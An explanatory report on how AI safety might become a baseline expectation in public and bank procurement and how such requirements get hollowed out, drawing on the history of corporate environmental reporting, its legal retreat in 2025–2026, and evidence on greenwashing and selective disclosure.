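# AI safety as a baseline procurement expectation, and how it could be hollowed out

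## What would it mean for AI safety to be a baseline procurement expectation?

A baseline procurement expectation is a condition that most buyers in a market treat as the minimum for considering a supplier. Data security has something like that standing in American city government. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva et al., 2024) found that all seven cities it studied had written their own standard terms for IT contracts, which required vendors to do things such as meet minimum data security standards. AI safety would have the same standing if a vendor that could not meet a safety condition lost most of its potential customers, however cheap or capable its product.

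Buyers could make AI safety a baseline expectation without a new law, and public buyers alone spend a lot on AI. The UK awarded 521 public AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, and US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026).

### One purchase, from market research to renewal

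Suppose a city wants an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about permits and parking fines. Its staff first work out what they need and look at what vendors sell. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to seek demonstrations at this stage that closely match the conditions the system will run in. A city could do the same, and could also send vendors a questionnaire about safety. Some cities borrow theirs from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies led by San José. The coalition's AI FactSheet covers topics such as training data and performance figures. A vendor can answer the questionnaire badly and still win unless some later step makes the answers affect the outcome.

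That step usually begins with the solicitation, the document in which the city describes its needs and invites bids. Here the city decides whether safety will be a gate, which a supplier must pass before its bid is considered, or a scored criterion, which earns points that a bidder can trade against price or performance. The UK government's guidance *Conditions of Participation* separates the two. Conditions of participation assess the supplier and can be pass-or-fail, while award criteria assess the bid.

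Making safety a minimum requirement, rather than one scored criterion among several, can change which vendor wins. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three for a live demonstration. Suppose a city used the same scale for five equally weighted criteria, one of them safety. Vendor A scores 3 on safety and 13 on everything else, for a total of 55. Vendor B scores 13 on safety and 10 on everything else, for a total of 53, so Vendor A wins. If the city had required at least 8 points for safety, it would have eliminated Vendor A before adding up the totals.

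Evaluation is also the time for the buyer to try the system. OMB required federal agencies to test proposed systems before award "to the greatest extent practicable", and the Open Contracting Partnership, in *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), recommends a paid pilot. The cities in the interviews often could not do this because they had to sign a contract before getting past the vendor's paywall. Several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared.

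Contracts make these expectations binding on vendors. OMB wanted federal contracts to let agencies monitor systems regularly, for example every quarter, and to require vendors to give agencies access and time for their own evaluations. The agency must choose the test data, which should resemble real use and stay hidden from the vendor, since a vendor that has seen the test can tune the product to pass it. OMB also encouraged agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. Actual contracts often include less than this. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate. It put transparency provisions at 5.3% and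 fairness and accountability provisions at 2.4%, though it is unclear whether those are shares of all provisions or of the boilerplate. One city in the interviews discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

Products keep changing after the contract is signed. City employees described vendors adding AI features under existing contracts and refusing to let the city opt out. Renewal therefore matters almost as much as the original award, because it gives the buyer a second chance to reject the product. OMB applied its rules to renewals as well as new contracts, and the Open Contracting Partnership advises a short first term with renewal tied to performance. Some of the state contracts run for a decade or more, which is longer than most AI products last, so renewal would come too late to affect them.

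A bank would follow much the same steps under different names. CSBS, the association of US state bank supervisors, lists five stages: planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. But the bank has a stronger motive to examine vendors closely. When it hires one, it remains as responsible for sound operation and legal compliance as if it did the work itself, as the Federal Reserve explains in *Third-Party Risk Management* (2024).

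Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches cities without a standard solicitation, through free subscriptions, donations, staff purchasing cards, or "piggybacking" on a contract that another government negotiated. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. Their conclusion rests on 19 interviews in seven mostly large cities, so "most" is an informed judgement, not a count. If it is roughly right, a safety requirement written into the standard solicitation would miss much of the AI a city uses. Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools.

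### Why the buyer depends on the seller's word

An AI vendor knows, or could find out, how often its assistant invents an answer, while the city sees only a sales demonstration. Economists call this gap information asymmetry. In the interviews, vendors did not volunteer basic facts, and one team bought a chatbot without ever discussing the risk of false information with the vendor.

Buyers who ask vendors for information may not get it. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency that was choosing between translation systems and asked one bidder how accurate its product was. The vendor called the figure proprietary, so the agency could not compare the bids. Banks meet the same refusals from much bigger suppliers, and the American Fintech Council (2026) has asked regulators not to criticise banks for failing to obtain information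 that dominant cloud and AI providers do not make commercially available.

Sometimes the seller does not know either. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) distinguishes providers, which build the underlying models, from distributors, which turn them into products. A small firm selling a parking-fines assistant may know little about how another company trained the model inside it.

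The evidence a buyer can get varies in how much it still has to take on trust:

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | What the buyer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation: a statement that the vendor meets a requirement | The vendor | The whole claim |
| Disclosure: details such as training data and test results | The vendor | That the details are accurate and nothing important is missing |
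| Rating: a score for the company or product | An outside agency | The agency's sources, and its choice of what to count |
| Certification: a statement that a product or organisation meets a written standard | An outside body | That the standard covers the right things and the checks were thorough |
| The buyer's own test | The buyer | That the test resembles real use and the product stays the same |

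The order reflects independence from the seller, not relevance. A certificate for a company's management procedures may be less informative about wrong answers on parking fines than a candid set of test results. The buyer's own test has limits too. If the city puts 500 representative questions to the assistant and finds no dangerous answer, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/500, or 0.6%. With 100,000 questions a year, that still allows up to 600 dangerous answers. The test would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

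### Three things a safety claim can be about

"Our AI is safe" can mean that the product behaves well in the buyer's own use, giving correct answers, treating residents fairly and keeping their data private. It can also mean that the developer manages risk well, with competent testing, an incident plan and perhaps a safety framework, which is a published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Or it can mean that the model will not contribute to severe harm to people outside the contract, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. A vendor can have good evidence for one of these claims and none for the others.

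Buyers have a direct interest in how a product behaves, because they pay when it fails. One city official negotiating with AI vendors wanted to know whether the vendor would cover the city "if we get sued for bias". The developer's risk management matters to a city less directly, mainly as a guide to how the product will behave after the next update, when today's test results no longer apply.

The interest in severe harm to outsiders is weaker still, and a formula that Tomei and colleagues use for the value of an AI investment helps to show why:

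RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value to the investor, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the standard deviation of that return, and λ the investor's aversion to risk. Lawsuits over wrong answers lower E(X), and uncertainty about how many there will be raises σ(X), so both give the city a reason to choose the safer product. But E(X) includes only the buyer's own returns unless someone deliberately adds harm to others. If the vendor's model has probability *p* of contributing to a disaster elsewhere that does damage *D*, a buyer acting for everyone would also subtract *pD*. Suppose two assistants perform identically for the city, but one costs $50,000 more and its developer's extra care reduces *pD* by $5 million. The city's own calculation would still favour the cheaper one, except to the extent that the damage would fall on its residents or return to it as liability.

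Even a city that did care would barely change *p* by refusing to buy, because developers sell the same model to many customers. If most buyers refused, *p* might change a good deal, which is the main reason to care whether safety becomes a shared expectation or remains the policy of a few conscientious buyers.

Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful about the market. They argue that developers that reduce risk will win capital and contracts, and that competitors will follow, although they do not think market forces alone can protect society. Their argument is plausible for risks that buyers bear and can see, but much weaker for *pD*.

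National governments are a partial exception, since they answer for many of the people whom a disaster would hurt. Polsky and Doty observe that they lead on catastrophic risk while cities and states deal with everyday uses of AI. But procurement rules can limit what even a willing government can require. The UK government guidance says that conditions of participation must be a proportionate means of ensuring that the supplier can perform the contract. A condition about privacy easily meets that test, but one about biological weapons looks much harder to defend in a contract for a parking-fines assistant.

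### How a requirement becomes hollow

Even if every buyer adopted a safety condition, AI systems could be no safer. A requirement is hollowed out when it stays in place and suppliers pass it at the same rate, but meeting it no longer helps secure the intended outcome. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many offices, policies and programmes because society regards them as proper, and gain legitimacy from them whether or not they improve the work. To protect that legitimacy, organisations let daily work diverge from the formal structure and rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

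In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) divided this drift, known as decoupling, into two kinds. In a policy–practice gap, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In a means–ends gap, it carries out the policy faithfully but does not get the intended result. They argued that the means–ends gap had become the more common and more consequential kind, and that it draws resources away from an organisation's core goals.

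City purchasing shows both the policy–practice gap and the means–ends gap. One city's policy treated "proprietary" as an unacceptable answer to questions about a model's performance, and an IT director turned down a purchase when the vendor gave that answer. Other cities had a policy–practice gap. Their reviewers had no authority to reject purchases, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed the city's standards. The means–ends gap appears when vendors do answer. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance figures but could not tell whether the figures were good. Vendors had also computed these figures on their own datasets, so comparing them meant little. The department had fully followed its procedure but was hardly better able to choose a safer system.

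Sellers can create the same gaps. A developer might publish a safety framework and ignore it, or follow it closely but use tests that miss dangerous behaviour.

Rules that get more companies to comply with a standard can make the standard worse at achieving its purpose. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) makes this argument about voluntary sustainability standards. Where outsiders struggle to see what companies do, what causes what, and what the results are, standard-setters guard against cheating with concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives. Companies then comply more but achieve less of the purpose, because rigid rules suit complicated and varied problems badly. The argument is theoretical, and the studies Wijen cites on whether such standards work have mixed results. But AI safety does seem opaque in all three ways, and if Wijen is right, a rising pass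 rate on a safety requirement would be poor evidence that anything had become safer.

One question is whether most buyers would come to treat AI safety as a minimum condition of sale. Another is whether meeting that condition would make AI systems any safer. Wide adoption and improved safety may conflict, because the requirement that spreads most easily could well be the one that vendors find cheapest to satisfy.

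## How did environmental reporting become expected, then required, then partly withdrawn?

At first, companies were free to ignore requests for environmental reports. By 2011 nearly all of the world's largest companies published some kind of report, although few governments required one. The European Union, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and California later made reporting a legal requirement. Since 2025 each of those requirements has been narrowed, stalled or partly blocked in court.

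### An oil spill and some pension funds

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. That September the Coalition for Environmentally Responsible Economies (CERES), a group of investors and environmental organizations, responded with the Valdez Principles, a ten-point code of conduct for companies. The code soon became known as the CERES Principles. Most of the points concerned conduct, such as cutting waste and restoring damaged land. In the last point, the coalition asked each company to assess itself every year and publish the result.

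CERES was responding to the spill, but it took its method from an older campaign. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a minister on the board of General Motors, wrote a code for American companies operating in apartheid South Africa, and shareholders spent the following decade pressing companies to sign it.

Officials who oversaw public pension funds in New York City and California backed CERES, which gave it leverage that environmental groups lacked. A pension fund can file a resolution at a company's annual meeting and vote on it. It also has a reason to care about whole industries. Serafeim explains in *ESG* that some improvements would pay if every firm in an industry made them, but would put a firm that acted alone at a disadvantage. Investors that own shares across the whole market and expect to hold them for decades can push all the firms at once.

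Even so, the early signatories were mostly small firms that already had a green reputation. No Fortune 500 company joined until the oil refiner Sun Company did in 1993. Outsiders could verify little of what signatories reported, because each company wrote its own assessment and could leave out whatever it preferred not to discuss.

### One questionnaire instead of dozens

During the 1990s more companies began to publish environmental reports, each in its own format, so readers could not compare them. In 1997 CERES and the Tellus Institute, a research organisation in Boston, set up the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) to write guidelines that any company could follow. GRI published the first version in 2000. It consulted unions, campaigners, accountants and companies as well as investors, which helped the guidelines win acceptance but also made them long. Companies decided for themselves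 which topics were important enough to report, and GRI's later standards let them omit a disclosure if they gave a reason such as confidentiality or missing data.

A company could therefore publish a long GRI report and still omit the one carbon figure an investor wanted. The Carbon Disclosure Project (now CDP), founded in London in 2000, addressed this by writing a questionnaire about greenhouse gas emissions and asking investors to sign it. In 2002 it sent the first one to 500 of the world's largest companies on behalf of 35 investors with $4.5 trillion in assets.

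Pooling the request made it harder for a company to ignore, because it came from 35 shareholders instead of one, and easier to answer, because a single response went to all of them. CDP also published the names of companies that did not reply, and later gave them an F.

In 2007, a few years after investors started using CDP, large purchasers including Walmart began using it to question their suppliers. Serafeim cites Walmart's suppliers as an example of firms that changed their behaviour after a customer added environmental criteria to its purchasing. Answering a questionnaire is a weaker condition than meeting such criteria. CDP also let companies restrict their answers to the investors or customers who had asked. By 2023, more than 23,000 companies were responding each year.

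The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched in 2006, increased the number of investors asking companies for environmental information. Investors who sign them promise, among other things, to seek "appropriate disclosure" on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues from the companies they own. The first 63 signatories managed about $6.5 trillion, and by 2021 signatories managed roughly $121 trillion. Much of that growth came through asset managers' clients. Pension funds and other clients put ESG questions into the documents they use to vet managers, which gave the managers a commercial reason to question companies.

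Totals of that size overstate how much investors wanted the answers. Serafeim warns that such totals encourage people to assume every investor now weighs ESG issues. Serafeim and Aaron Yoon found that most ESG news about companies barely moved their share prices. Investors seemed to react only when the news was likely to matter financially and had drawn attention from the media and others. Many signatories were probably asking for information because their own clients expected them to.

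Companies answered all the same. The accounting firm KPMG has tracked reporting since 1993, when it found reports from 12% of the hundred largest companies in each country it surveyed. The share reached 64% in 2011 and 79% in 2022. KPMG added many countries along the way, so the series is only a rough guide. Among the world's 250 largest companies by revenue the rise was faster and more complete:

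| Year | Share of the world's 250 largest companies that reported |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 35% |
| 2005 | 64% |
| 2011 | 95% |
| 2022 | 96% |

Almost all of the increase came before the EU's first general reporting law took effect in 2017. National rules explain some of it, since France had required social and environmental reporting from listed companies since the early 2000s and Denmark from large companies since 2009. But most of these companies were not subject to such a law, and the timing fits the spread of GRI, CDP and the PRI much better. However, KPMG counted only whether a report existed, so a thin report counted as much as a full one.

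### Why the voluntary standards merged

By the mid-2010s a large company might follow GRI's guidelines, fill in CDP's questionnaire, consult the industry metrics of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) and reply to several ESG rating agencies. Companies complained about the cost, and investors said they still could not compare firms.

Financial regulators worried instead that investors who did not know which companies were exposed to climate change, or to a rapid shift away from fossil fuels, might misprice those companies and then sell in a panic. In December 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) under Michael Bloomberg. The task force's 2017 report recommended 11 disclosures covering governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

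The TCFD also asked what climate change might do to a company, whereas CERES had asked what the company was doing to the environment. This was a much narrower subject, but it made climate disclosure look like ordinary financial information, which central banks and finance directors could support without taking a view on environmental policy. The recommendations remained voluntary, and a company could leave out much of the detail on strategy and metrics if it judged the information immaterial. In its last status report, in 2023, the task force found that 58% of the large companies it reviewed had made at least five of the 11 disclosures, up from 18% two years earlier, but only 4% had made all 11.

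In 2020 five of the main standard-setting and reporting bodies, including GRI, CDP and SASB, said they would work towards a single system. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting rules that most countries use, created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in 2021 and took over SASB's parent organisation the next year. In June 2023 the ISSB issued its first two standards, built around the four headings of the TCFD, which then disbanded.

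Governments helped bring this about, because a regulator that wants to require reporting needs a text it can adopt, and competing voluntary codes are awkward to write into law. The accounting bodies also had a place in the existing system of company accounts and audits, which campaigners had never had. Two of the older organisations kept separate roles. GRI continued to write standards for readers beyond investors, and CDP kept its questionnaire but aligned it with the ISSB's climate standard. The ISSB cannot make anyone report, so its standards bind companies only where a government or stock exchange adopts them. A company that uses them may withhold commercially sensitive information about its opportunities, but not about its risks.

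### Governments make it compulsory

The EU legislated before the merger was complete. A 2014 directive required listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on the environment, their workforce, human rights and corruption, starting with the 2017 financial year. The European Commission later put the number of companies covered at about 11,700. Companies could choose their own reporting framework, and a company with no policy on a topic could explain why it had none. National governments could also let companies omit matters under negotiation if disclosure would seriously harm them commercially. Investors complained that the resulting reports were patchy. Their complaint carried more weight after 2021, when the EU began to require fund managers to report on the sustainability of their own investments, because fund managers needed data from companies to do so.

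In 2022 the EU replaced the 2014 law with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which took away most of companies' choice by imposing detailed European standards and required an outside check of their reports. It also combined CERES's question with the TCFD's. Under "double materiality", as the Council of the EU's *Corporate sustainability* explains, companies describe how their business affects society and the economy, and how society and the economy affect the business. The law covered listed companies and any large company that met two of three tests: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. The Commission expected about 50,000 companies to report. The first group reported in 2025, on data for 2024.

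California acted next, in October 2023, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that apply to companies doing business in the state, public or private, wherever they are based. The Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, SB 261, requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on climate-related financial risk every two years. The appeals court that later ruled on the laws estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

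SB 253 uses the standard division of emissions into three scopes, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the company's value chain, from the supplier's factory to the customer's use of the product. A company can work out Scopes 1 and 2 from its own meters and bills, but for Scope 3 it has to ask other firms for data or estimate.

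The SEC adopted a national rule in March 2024 by three votes to two. Its 2022 proposal had included Scope 3 emissions for many companies, but the SEC dropped that requirement after heavy opposition. The final rule required only larger companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only if they judged them material. It also covered how companies manage climate risks and how severe weather affects their accounts.

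### The retreat, 2025–2026

The SEC rule never took effect. Business groups and Republican state attorneys general sued, as the Associated Press (2026) reports, and the Commission suspended the rule within a month of adopting it. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the Commission voted to stop defending the rule in March 2025, after a change of administration, and that in September 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again. On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the rule entirely, which it now considers an overreach of its authority and too costly for the benefit to investors. Public comments closed on 3 August. The repeal does not appear to be final as of early December 2026, but companies do not have to follow the rule while it is suspended.

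Widespread voluntary reporting had made a law easier to write, but it later gave opponents an argument for repeal, which was that the law was unnecessary. The notice in *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small businesses within the US government, raises the possibility that existing rules and "market-driven" ESG frameworks already capture the information.

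Europe kept its law but narrowed it. In February 2025 the Commission proposed the "Omnibus", a package meant to reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive. The resulting *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (European Union, 2026) quotes an official report on competitiveness that called sustainability reporting "a major source of regulatory burden". It limits the CSRD to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The Commission's proposal would have removed about 80% of companies from the law's scope, according to Albuquerque (2025) in *Answer given by Ms Albuquerque on behalf of the European Commission*, while the law firm Ropes & Gray, cited by ESG Dive, expects the final version to remove 90%.

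XBRL International's *CSRD revisions and digital reporting update from the European Commission* reports that about 6,500 companies are still covered by the CSRD. If that figure is comparable with the Commission's earlier ones, the EU will now require reports from fewer companies than it did under the 2014 directive, but will require more from each. Firms outside Europe get even more relief. ESG Today's *Omnibus Cuts Non-EU Companies in the Scope of CSRD* gives an official estimate that the number covered will fall from around 10,000 to 1,200.

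The companies that stay in scope will also report less than the original CSRD demanded. In July 2026 the Commission adopted new standards that cut the mandatory data points by more than 60%, according to Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026). They apply from the 2027 financial year. Companies may now omit trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, information that would seriously damage their commercial position. The Omnibus also dropped the plan to move outside checks on these reports from "limited" assurance, in which the auditor looks for signs that something is wrong, to the more thorough "reasonable" assurance if a feasibility study supported it.

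The directive's treatment of suppliers bears most directly on procurement. Companies that had to report on their value chains sent questionnaires to their suppliers, including small ones that the CSRD did not cover. According to the directive, there was evidence that these requests had become disproportionate. Suppliers with up to 1,000 employees now have a legal right to refuse questions that go beyond a simpler voluntary standard, and a company that asks such questions must tell them they can refuse. This limit applies only to information that a company gathers for its sustainability report. A buyer may still ask for the same facts to manage its own risks.

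EU countries have until 19 March 2027 to write the changes into national law. In the meantime, the largest of the first-wave companies must keep reporting, but those that fall below the new thresholds can be exempt for 2025 and 2026.

In California, the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several state business groups argued in court that both laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, partly sided with them. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court distinguished between types of information. It found that the state can probably require Scope 1 and 2 figures because they are facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment decisions. The judges compared these figures to product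 warnings and credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% under such mandatory reporting.

The court thought that requiring Scope 3 reporting was probably unconstitutional, because it concerns other firms' conduct and is too weakly linked to what investors need to know. All three judges agreed that SB 261 would probably fail, because it makes companies share "value-laden" judgements on a politically contested subject (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). One judge would have blocked both laws completely.

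The first SB 253 reports were due the next day, and the state had made them easy to produce. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) describes the terms. California had already moved the deadline from August to November. A company that was collecting Scope 1 and 2 data by 5 December 2024 had to report, but it could submit an existing annual report or figures it had already given to a voluntary programme. A company with no such data could send a statement on its letterhead that it was not submitting a report, so in this first year the state mostly collected data that companies had already chosen to measure.

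The ruling decides only which claims are likely to succeed. The trial court must now determine whether SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 provision. If it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be struck down. The Chamber of Commerce has said it will seek permanent injunctions.

### From scandal to reversal

A scandal over an oil spill gave a small group of powerful investors an opening to question companies. Their questions led to common reporting templates, which governments turned into law, and a political reversal followed. The evidence is strongest for the link between templates and law. The ISSB built its standards on the TCFD's headings so that governments could adopt them, and California accepted voluntary reports as compliance with SB 253. The spill probably mattered less than its place at the start suggests, since CERES already had the Sullivan code to imitate and large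 companies ignored the CERES principles for years afterwards.

The reversal is harder to explain. Legal requirements made reporting harder to ignore, which gave companies a stronger reason to fight it and a law to challenge in court. But the SEC's rule had passed by one vote and lost its majority on the commission after an election, so it might have survived if the election had gone differently. Europe retreated more because of worries about competitiveness, and because the CSRD affected small suppliers as well as the large companies it applied to.

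The cuts in Europe and California were nevertheless similar. Both places still require large companies to report measurements of their own emissions, which many had been giving to CDP for years. Lawmakers and judges were much less willing to protect requirements for companies to gather information from other firms. California's judges also objected to forcing companies to make judgements about the future.

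The First Amendment restrains governments, not private parties, so an investor or corporate customer can still demand Scope 3 figures as a condition of doing business. Some have lost enthusiasm. Czarnezki, Martin and Ballan (2025), in *AI & ESG*, note that Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, wrote of "energy pragmatism" instead of ESG in a 2024 letter to investors, but also find that companies and investors have kept using ESG data through the backlash. The 1989 coalition, now called Ceres, still supports California's laws.

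New York City's pension funds also still ask companies for climate information, but would prefer not to have to do it alone. Nina Chen, a climate finance officer for the city's comptroller, said in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) that a large investor can have its asset managers question companies one at a time, but that this is costly and inefficient. Smaller investors are less likely to get an answer. Shareholder resolutions, which gave the early campaigners much of their leverage, may also become harder to use. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, October 2026) describes an SEC plan to change the rules for them.

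## Did environmental reports and claims match what companies did?

When companies could choose what to say, their claims often did not match what they did. About half of the green claims that assessors checked for the European Commission in 2020 were vague, misleading or unfounded, and American chemical companies that joined their industry's environmental programme improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. Compulsory reporting has a better record. After Britain and the United States made companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those emissions fell by about 8% relative to comparable companies or plants abroad.

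A company can mislead shoppers about a product and still cut its emissions, so the findings on advertising and pollution don't necessarily contradict each other. But some voluntary schemes also had poor results on pollution, which raises the question of what the compulsory ones did differently.

### How common is greenwashing?

The most quoted figures come from the Commission's 2020 study, in which assessors judged whether 150 claims were clear, accurate and backed by evidence. EEAS's *Consumer protection*, a summary from the EU's diplomatic service, reports that 53.3% of the claims (80) were vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% (60) were unsubstantiated. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the larger figure counts vague claims together with false ones. The Commission also used the figures to argue for a new law.

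In other counts, the share found faulty ranges from about half to nearly all. The Commission and national consumer authorities examined 344 claims by online traders and judged almost half of them exaggerated, false or deceptive, according to The Brussels Times' *Almost half of online environmental claims are false*. The authorities had chosen claims that already looked doubtful, so the result is weak evidence about claims in general. In North America, the marketing firm TerraChoice looked at 1,018 products in 2007 and faulted the claims on all but one. Two years later it faulted the claims on 98% of 2,219 products.

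TerraChoice's totals are so high because it applied a strict test. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) explain in *Greenwash* that its most common complaint by far, made against 57% of the products in 2007, was the "hidden tradeoff". For example, a paper company might call its product green because of the recycled content and ignore the energy, water and timber used to make it. Such claims are usually true but incomplete. Misleading claims are clearly common, but many mislead by omission, so the percentage depends heavily on how much omission the assessor will tolerate.

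The European Commission's *Green claims* page reports that verification is weak or non-existent for half of all green labels, even though a label implies that somebody has checked. The page counts 230 sustainability labels and 100 green energy labels in the EU.

### Voluntary programmes that flattered their members

Companies can mislead with accurate numbers as well as with words. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy set up a voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions. A company could report its total emissions or only the results of particular projects. Suppose an electric utility cut emissions by 50,000 tonnes by refitting one power station but emitted 200,000 tonnes more at its others. It could report a reduction of 50,000 tonnes without breaking any rule.

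Utilities seem to have done much the same in practice. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Kim and Lyon, which found that from 1995 to 2003 participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and that utilities that did not participate cut their emissions. A buyer who used the register to pick a cleaner supplier would therefore, on average, have picked a worse one.

Responsible Care is a more ambitious example. The chemical industry created it after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The main American trade association required its members to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. Members assessed their own progress, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

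King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the programme had cleaner factories. Federal law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals whether or not the owner belonged to the programme, so they did not have to rely on what members said about themselves. They compared each factory's releases with the amount expected for its size and industry, and tracked the difference over time. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

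This looks like a policy–practice gap. King and Lenox blamed opportunism. A company with a poor record gains the most from belonging to a respectable association, and without sanctions it has to do little in return. Their comparison shows that a buyer could not have used membership as a sign of faster improvement. It does not show that joining made any company dirtier, because companies chose whether to join, and members may have differed from non-members in ways that would have slowed their progress anyway.

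The industry responded by replacing the programme's old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, both by 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the paper that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that self-regulation works when campaigners or the threat of legislation discipline the members, and when someone impartial evaluates compliance.

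### Who reports only the good news?

Lyon and Maxwell built a mathematical model of selective disclosure, in which a manager may withhold facts but cannot lie. The firm has two activities that affect the environment, and each succeeds with probability *r*. A success is worth *u* to the firm, and a failure is worth a smaller amount, *d*. The manager has a probability *θ* of learning how each activity turned out. Investors know *r* and *θ* but not what the manager has learned.

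Managers can therefore pass off concealment as ignorance. If a firm reports one success and nothing else, the manager may be concealing a failure or may not know about the other activity. An activist investigates firms that make such reports but leaves alone firms that report nothing. The activist finds a hidden failure with probability *α* and imposes a penalty *P* on the firm, perhaps by organising a boycott, so the expected penalty for greenwashing is *αP*.

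The choice is difficult only for a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Suppose a success is worth $9 million, a failure is worth nothing, and the manager has an even chance of learning each result. The table shows how much investors would value two firms, less any expected penalty. Investors expect half of activities to succeed at one firm, which has a middling reputation, and nine in ten at the other.

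| What the firm reports | Middling firm (*r* = 0.5) | Well-regarded firm (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | $9.0m | $9.0m |
| Only the success, no penalty | $12.0m | $16.4m |
| Only the success, expected penalty of $5m | at most $8.5m | at most $12.1m |
| Nothing | $6.0m | at least $14.0m |

Investors arrive at the $12 million valuation by allowing for the possibility that the manager is dishonest. When they see one success from the middling firm, they consider an ignorant manager (probability 2*rθ*(1−*θ*) = 0.25) twice as likely as a dishonest one (probability 2*r*(1−*r*)*θ*² = 0.125). An ignorant manager's firm is worth $13.5 million on average, because the unknown activity may have succeeded, while a dishonest manager's firm is worth $9 million. Weighting these values two to one gives $12 million, so greenwashing pays even though investors know that some firms do it.

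With no penalty, both firms report only the success. With an expected penalty of $5 million, the middling firm does best by reporting everything and the well-regarded firm by reporting nothing. The well-regarded firm stays silent because investors already assume that it performs well, and a full report would reveal a failure they did not expect.

Lyon and Maxwell prove a general version of this result. Raising the expected penalty always reduces greenwashing, but it can increase or reduce the information the public gets. Once the penalty is large enough to stop greenwashing, a firm with a mixed record reports everything if *r* is below 1/(2−*θ*) and nothing if *r* is above it. In the example, that threshold is two thirds. If managers were certain to know their own results, *θ* and the threshold would both be 1. Withholding results would then no longer help a firm, because investors would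 take any missing result for a failure.

Better internal measurement therefore makes penalties more useful. In the model, however, firms have no reason to invest in it, since a manager who measures everything can no longer plead ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments may have to push firms to adopt environmental management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to track its effects on the environment. They do not assume that such systems reduce pollution, so the only benefit in the model is that managers can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

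After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, major oil companies, including those not involved in the accident, on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. Companies in polluting industries were more likely than others to respond to shareholder resolutions by answering CDP's climate questionnaire. In one set of interviews, some managers said they avoided publicising their good works for fear of looking self-serving. Activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg mocked BP for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, while Exxon, which was openly sceptical about climate change, attracted less attention.

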